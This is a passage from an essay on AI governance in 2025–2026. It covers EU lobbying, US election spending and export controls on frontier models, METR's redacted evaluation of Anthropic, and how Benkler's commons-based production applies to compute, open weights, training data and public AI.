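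These powers do a good deal to change who holds the data, because the Commission no longer depends on what a provider chooses to tell it. They do less to change who shapes the rules, because the Commission can only fine a provider for breaching a duty that already exists. Suppose rental agents screen tenants with a general-purpose model that turns away applicants from ethnic minorities. The second draft's original list would have required the provider to test for this bias, but under the third draft's wording, an inspector who found it would first have to show that the provider should have foreseen it.

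So the companies appear to have weakened particular duties while failing to stop the law. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) emphasises the second point, arguing that Europe's rules offer vital lessons as many countries move away from binding regulation. That is a fair defence of having a code, but it doesn't explain why discrimination had to be removed from the mandatory list.

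### Elections and export controls in the United States

The United States had no comparable federal law to lobby over in 2026, and much of the industry's money went into trying to influence who would write one. The money went through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

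Two rival networks spent the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists its largest donors as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The public record is incomplete because Leading the Future also has a non-profit affiliate that does not have to name its donors.

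Of the $50.7 million that the two networks put into the primaries, Sledge counted $21.3 million spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First supported Bores and outspent its rival by a wide margin, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina lost despite $4.8 million in support from committees linked to Leading the Future, the most they spent on a competitive race. The same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

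Judged by results, the money bought little, but it may have made legislators more cautious. A state legislator who saw Leading the Future spend more than $8 million against Bores might hesitate to sponsor a similar bill, and election results would not show that hesitation. The industry also paid for both sides, which complicates Benkler's argument, or at least a crude version of it, because Anthropic's money supported the kind of safeguards that critics of industry usually want. Still, if two groups of companies finance the main positions in a debate, voters hear a lot about the rules that companies can accept and perhaps less about other rules.

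Meanwhile, on 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a framework under which developers could volunteer unreleased models for review. The order expressly did not create a licensing system, and Just Security argued that it could not lawfully have done so without a statute authorising one.

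Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) wrote that the administration had forced Anthropic to pull both models from the market. Both descriptions can be true if Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Both models returned on 1 July. By then, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI had agreed to offer its new GPT-5.6 models at first only to a few organisations that the government had vetted. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default".

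The government's action against Anthropic is hard to explain as simple capture, in which companies get the rules they pay for. The industry had relied heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, and by late June some in it were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The action does not appear to be a favour to Anthropic's largest rival either, since the government restricted OpenAI within weeks. Anthropic had quarrelled with the administration over limits on the military use of Claude, so its case may have involved retaliation as well as security, but retaliation would mean a government bullying a company, which is close to the opposite of capture.

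Benkler was concerned about more than companies getting their way, though. He proposed three remedies, independent expertise, shared data and public accountability, and the American system does badly on them. The benchmark is classified. The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. University researchers therefore cannot check whether the government held back the right models, and a company that wants a quick release has a strong incentive to win favor with the officials who decide. Industry could later capture such a system without any change in its written rules. The industry may also be partly responsible for the system. Leading the Future's donors were paying to keep regulation light, and without a statute to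 define dangerous models and set out a procedure, officials used a power that Congress had designed for exports.

### What companies let outsiders see

The public depends mostly on companies for information about what their most advanced models can do. Some have begun to invite outsiders in. In October 2026 Anthropic gave what it called employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models. METR had been examining Anthropic's internal data since mid-August and interviewing its staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research.

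METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's help with the research was the most likely reason. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that METR takes donations but no payment from the companies it assesses. It does accept free use of their models. That funding is fairly independent by industry standards, so the harder issue here is control of the data.

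The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted parts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

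Anthropic did not suppress bad news. In a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Outsiders could not have reached those conclusions from published papers.

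Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a serious one. If rapid progress is itself a danger, publishing the methods behind it could make other companies faster and everyone less safe. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic adds that some of its information could help malicious actors, which is plainly true of a model that can find ways into computer systems. It also says that some information is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. But a method that would help a reckless competitor would help any other competitor too, so Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, also had a commercial reason to withhold it. A reader of the redacted report cannot tell which concern led Anthropic to remove a given passage.

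Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written before METR's report came out, that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. That seems right in this case, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers were uncertain how to put it together. Letting other experts examine the data matters more when experts disagree about what the data mean.

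European law already gives some researchers a right to company data, although from a different kind of company. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers very large online platforms and search engines, such as TikTok, YouTube and Google Search. This access is close to what Benkler called for in 2019. To qualify, researchers must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and commit to publishing their results free of charge, according to the European Commission (2025). They must also show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A platform may object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but a public regulator decides whether the objection is valid, whereas Anthropic made the decision itself in METR's case.

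The right has been slow to give researchers any data. One team asked for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. According to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), the Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026 that the application failed five of its seven criteria, in part because the team had not proved its independence from commercial interests in enough detail. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission, and that a Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained data. METR completed its whole assessment of Anthropic in about 11 weeks, while the TikTok team waited about 16 weeks for a rejection.

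## What commons-based production implies for AI

Benkler's 2019 remedies would let outsiders check what technology companies build. His older work on commons-based peer production was more ambitious because it described how people could build things without those companies. Its implications for AI are mostly inferred.

### How peer production works

Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, started from a puzzle about free software. In the 1930s, the economist Ronald Coase had explained that firms form where giving orders is cheaper than buying everything in a market, which has costs such as drawing up and enforcing contracts. Yet most of the programmers who wrote the Linux operating system were neither following a boss's orders nor responding to prices.

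Benkler's explanation is that people often know better than any manager which creative tasks suit them. Suppose a retired teacher who collects Roman coins notices that a Wikipedia article misdates one. She knows she can fix it and does, in five minutes. A publisher would have to discover the mistake, find her and agree a fee, which would cost more than the correction is worth.

Commons-based production works only for some projects. The work must be modular, so that people can make the parts separately, and most parts must be small. Combining the parts, which includes keeping out incompetent and malicious contributions, must take little effort. Wikipedia meets all these conditions, since its articles are separate, an edit can be a single comma, and other volunteers can quickly reverse a bad one. With enough contributors, each needs only a weak motive. A job of 30,000 hours comes to two hours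 each for 15,000 people, and curiosity or the respect of peers is enough to motivate that. Money can even discourage volunteers. Benkler suspected that volunteer moderators had left AOL's discussion boards when they realised that their work was making the company more valuable, though he noted that free software had survived some contributors making billions.

The parts of an operating system are harder to combine than those of an encyclopedia. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, decides what goes into the official version, but he has to persuade people, because anyone who disagrees may take the code and develop it differently. The licence stops any contributor from taking exclusive control of the joint work.

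In *The Wealth of Networks*, Benkler (2006) explained why such projects had become common. Few people could afford a printing press or television transmitter, but about a billion now had the computers and connections needed to produce information. He wrote that this arrangement would last as long as ownership of the physical capital stayed widely distributed and regulation did not make existing information artificially expensive.

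### Benkler's revisions

Ten years later, in *Degrees of Freedom, Dimensions of Power*, Benkler (2016) compared two episodes. In March 2000 AOL tried to withdraw Gnutella, a file-sharing program that two of its employees had released the day before. AOL failed because the source code was already out under a free licence. In February 2014 Apple, which controlled what iPhone owners could install, rejected a game from its app store that mocked the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un.

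Apple had what Benkler calls a control point, a place in a technical system where one actor can decide what others may do. He described six: app stores, mobile networks, home broadband, cloud computing, large collections of personal data, and the copy protection that Netflix wanted in web standards. Amazon used one in 2009 when it deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles, saying the seller lacked the rights. Benkler's remedies were mostly technical, such as wireless networks users own and encryption they control, but he accepted that app stores might eventually need regulation.

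By 2019, Benkler, in *A Political Economy of Utopia?*, conceded that outside a few early successes the growth of nonmarket production "has stalled". Facebook runs on open internet protocols, and Linux runs inside countless devices that companies control centrally. Firms had used the open parts as a cheap input and built "new bottlenecks above and below the open layers". He listed five ways in which commons strategies fail:

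1. Companies and states can pursue a strategy for longer, and with more focus, than scattered users can. They use this advantage to regain control over or around the open parts. Phone carriers' Wi-Fi overshadowed community networks, for instance, and apps increasingly displaced the web browser.
2. Commons projects develop hierarchies and inequities of their own, as disputes over governance and gender balance at Wikipedia and in free software made clear.
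3. Open networks give a lot of room to hateful and harmful behaviour, so people end up wanting a platform or a government to police it.
4. People have to earn a living, and markets produce things they like. Streaming subscriptions paid for a great deal of good professional television, which fan videos had not replaced.
5. States are still necessary to counter market power, pay for large public goods, redistribute wealth and give most people basic security.

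Benkler thought companies and states had mostly regained control when the internet's users changed from skilled enthusiasts to a broad public, most of whom couldn't or didn't care to use the freedoms it offered. Wikipedia and the big free software projects had resisted that control, but nearly twenty years later they were still his main examples of commons-based production.

### Computing power, weights, data and applications

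Benkler's conditions fit some layers of AI much better than others, and they fit computing power worst. A Wikipedia editor needs only a cheap laptop. The largest AI data centre, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI says that four in five of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so New Carlisle may not be ahead of Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, but no plausible error would make either site something volunteers could build. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Even a leading developer may depend on a competitor for computing power, as Anthropic does when it uses Colossus 1, which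 SpaceXAI owns.

Volunteers have pooled computing power before, though. Benkler cited SETI@home, whose 4.5 million participants lent their idle computers to a search for alien radio signals. If all those computers had run at once at 200 watts each, they would have drawn 900 megawatts, close to what New Carlisle can supply. So the amount of hardware is not the only obstacle. SETI@home could split its recordings into chunks that each computer analysed alone. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to process different data and then combine their results before any can take the next step, and home internet connections are far too slow for that. Researchers have developed methods that let distant machines exchange results less often. If those methods worked for the largest models, training would become more modular, but someone would still have to own the chips.

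The weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, look more like a commons. Copying them costs almost nothing, and one person's copy takes nothing from anyone else. But they are hard to improve collaboratively. A Wikipedia editor can correct a date without changing the next sentence, but nobody can reliably make such an isolated change to a model. Two groups that each retrain a copy also can't simply combine their improvements as Linux programmers do.

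Training data fits Benkler's conditions best, because people can write, translate and check text in small pieces, and volunteers had already produced a great deal of it before anyone trained a chatbot. Applications also fit up to a point, since one person with an AI coding tool can now write a program that once took a team. But if the program relies on a company's model, the company can raise the price, forbid a use or withdraw the model, much as Apple could with the game about Kim.

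### Open-weight models

Anyone may download the parameters of an open-weight model, even if its developer keeps the training data and methods secret. Users can run the model privately, adapt it, and keep it after the developer stops supporting it. No company can delete it from their disks, as Amazon deleted Orwell's novels from customers' Kindles. In his 2016 essay, Benkler values having several routes around any one source of power, and by that standard open-weight models are a real gain.

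Releasing a model's weights also leaves several control points in place. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory for its weights, or at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A hospital without such machines would rent them from a cloud company, a bottleneck below the open layer. Its doctors might reach the model through office software from the same company, a bottleneck above it. The hospital could at least move to another host, which limits what the first can charge. But nobody outside the developer can make it publish the next version, or rebuild the current one without the data and methods. Users of an open-weight model usually receive only the finished product, whereas Linux programmers have everything they need to continue without any particular company.

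Some people oppose the open release of the most capable models on safety grounds, regardless of who profits. Criminals can also use a model that finds ways into computer systems, and anyone who has the weights can train away its safeguards. The developer also can't recall a model once its weights are published. Anthropic was able to withdraw two models when the US government made it do so in June 2026, but if it had published the weights, copies would have stayed on machines around the world.

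Supporters of open release reply that closed models concentrate power in a few companies and in the governments that can pressure them. Benkler made a similar argument about encryption. He granted that the internet's open design had helped criminals, but said that giving officials access to everyone's messages assumes that the agencies are effective and that oversight restrains them. He thought the record since 2001 gave little reason to trust that oversight.

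The argument is weaker for AI because encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, whereas a capable model can attack as well as defend. Benkler would also keep the open design only until someone could show that the risks of rapid innovation "vastly and reliably outweigh their benefits". That would be hard to show for a model that drafts letters and summarises reports, but it may well be true of one that could help a small group kill thousands of people, and nobody could undo an open release. His theory therefore supports open release as a default for less dangerous models, but it gives no way to tell when a model is too dangerous. Developers would have to settle that by testing a model before they publish it, preferably with testers they don't employ.

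### The open web as training data

Benkler's 2002 reasoning implies that a company can train a model on Wikipedia without doing harm. Reading an article does not use it up, and a project can carry any number of free-riders as long as they do not undermine production. Harm begins when contributors feel exploited and leave, as the AOL moderators may have done, or when new ones stop arriving, and whether AI has this effect is an empirical question.

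*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) provides the best measurement of how AI search answers have affected visits to Wikipedia. Google began placing these answers above its search results for all American users in May 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German and in French, because Google had not yet made the feature standard in most of the countries where people read those editions. By December 2024, English articles had lost 5.45 per cent of their search visits relative to the German ones and 4.82 per cent relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. Only around 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole loss occurred there, American readers made roughly 12 to 14 per cent fewer visits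 from search.

*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google disputes the measure of referrals. Another possible weakness is that English speakers may have taken up chatbots faster than Germans or French people in the same months, which would also reduce their searches. Wikipedia could also lose readers without losing editors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier work on ChatGPT that found clear declines in readership for some Wikipedia articles but weaker evidence of reduced editing. They also cite a study in which commenting on Reddit increased after Google's AI answers appeared, perhaps because those answers often link to Reddit.

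The fall at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, is much larger. In *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, Vincent and Pham collect figures showing that new questions were down about 78 per cent in a year by late 2025. A programmer who once posted a question now solves the problem with a coding agent, often faster, and the record of the solution may go to an AI company, which can use it to train a model that helps the next programmer. Vincent and Pham call the result a "quasi-enclosure" rather than simple theft from a commons. The public still benefits, but only for as long as the companies choose to offer access cheaply. The term is more accurate than "enclosure" because it accounts for why many people feel better off while the shared archive stops growing.

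AI has made it harder for open-source software projects to meet one of Benkler's conditions, that combining contributions should take little effort. Before AI, a programmer had to understand a project to write a plausible change, and that effort kept out many bad ones. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined 294 projects and found that people submitted more changes in 2025 but projects accepted a smaller share. For one-time contributors, the acceptance rate was 18 per cent lower than earlier trends predicted. This comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that year, but maintainers' own accounts are consistent with the findings. The cURL project stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026, after the share that were valid fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

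Maintainers often respond by shutting strangers out, which also keeps out the newcomers who might have replaced them. AI may eventually help, since Benkler listed automation among the ways to make contributions easier to combine, and a model that writes code can also review it. Pay is a separate problem. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which AI coding raises productivity but leaves society worse off if maintainers earn money only through direct contact with users, because the agents read the documentation and the users never visit it. That result depends on maintainers having no other income, such as a salary or a grant.

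Website owners have also begun to restrict access to their content. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026), written for the advocacy group Public Knowledge and the licensing organisation Creative Commons, calls this "defensive enclosure". It is a response to what the paper calls extractive enclosure, in which dominant companies treat shared knowledge as free raw material and lock up the best of it through exclusive deals. A Creative Commons text that The Living Library republished lists defences such as stricter licences, blocks on automated visitors, and fees for access to data. Most of these can't distinguish an AI company from an archive or a university, so they shut out all three.

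Defensive enclosure threatens Benkler's second proviso, that information should stay cheap. He worried that regulation would raise the price, but here private owners are raising it. A large AI company can pay for licences that a university cannot afford. Keeping everything open does not remove the imbalance because, as Vincent points out, open data may favour private companies with more computing power over non-profits and public projects. A sensible compromise would set terms by purpose, with free access for research and preservation and obligations for commercial training. The plans in Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) go some way towards this, with tools to protect public-interest uses and work to make attribution normal in AI. But voluntary signals are unlikely to be enough. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite an estimate that 30 per cent of automated visits already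 ignore sites' explicit instructions, and they want lawmakers to impose change where incentives fail.

### Public AI

If volunteers can't own the machines and companies won't share control of them, the remaining candidate is the state. Benkler's fifth point is that commons projects still need it. He mentioned public AI approvingly in December 2025 but didn't say how to run it. As one part of public AI, Vincent and Pham propose publicly provided computing to run models for users, so that access would not depend on company subsidies.

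Switzerland went further in September 2025, when two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained it on a public supercomputer and published the training data and methods along with the weights, so other researchers can study how they made it or improve on it. They also left out material from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. Apertus therefore avoids two of the problems with ordinary open-weight models, secrecy about training and disregard for the people who wrote the data.

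Apertus does not solve the problem of scale. It was well behind the best commercial models when it came out, and catching up would cost far more than universities usually spend. Even Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). A public model can be useful without being the most capable, for instance in minority languages or in offices that must keep records private. But its funding would be vulnerable to the political pressure that American researchers faced when the National Science Foundation cancelled their grants.

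A publicly funded model could still be undemocratic, since researchers and officials could run it without consulting anyone. Benkler's conditions suggest that the state would pay for the computing power, while volunteers would do the work that comes in small pieces, such as correcting text in their own languages, writing test questions and reporting errors. Someone would still have to decide what goes into each training run. Linux contributors who dislike Torvalds's decisions can take the code and develop their own version, but people who disagreed with a public AI project would need a supercomputer to do the same.
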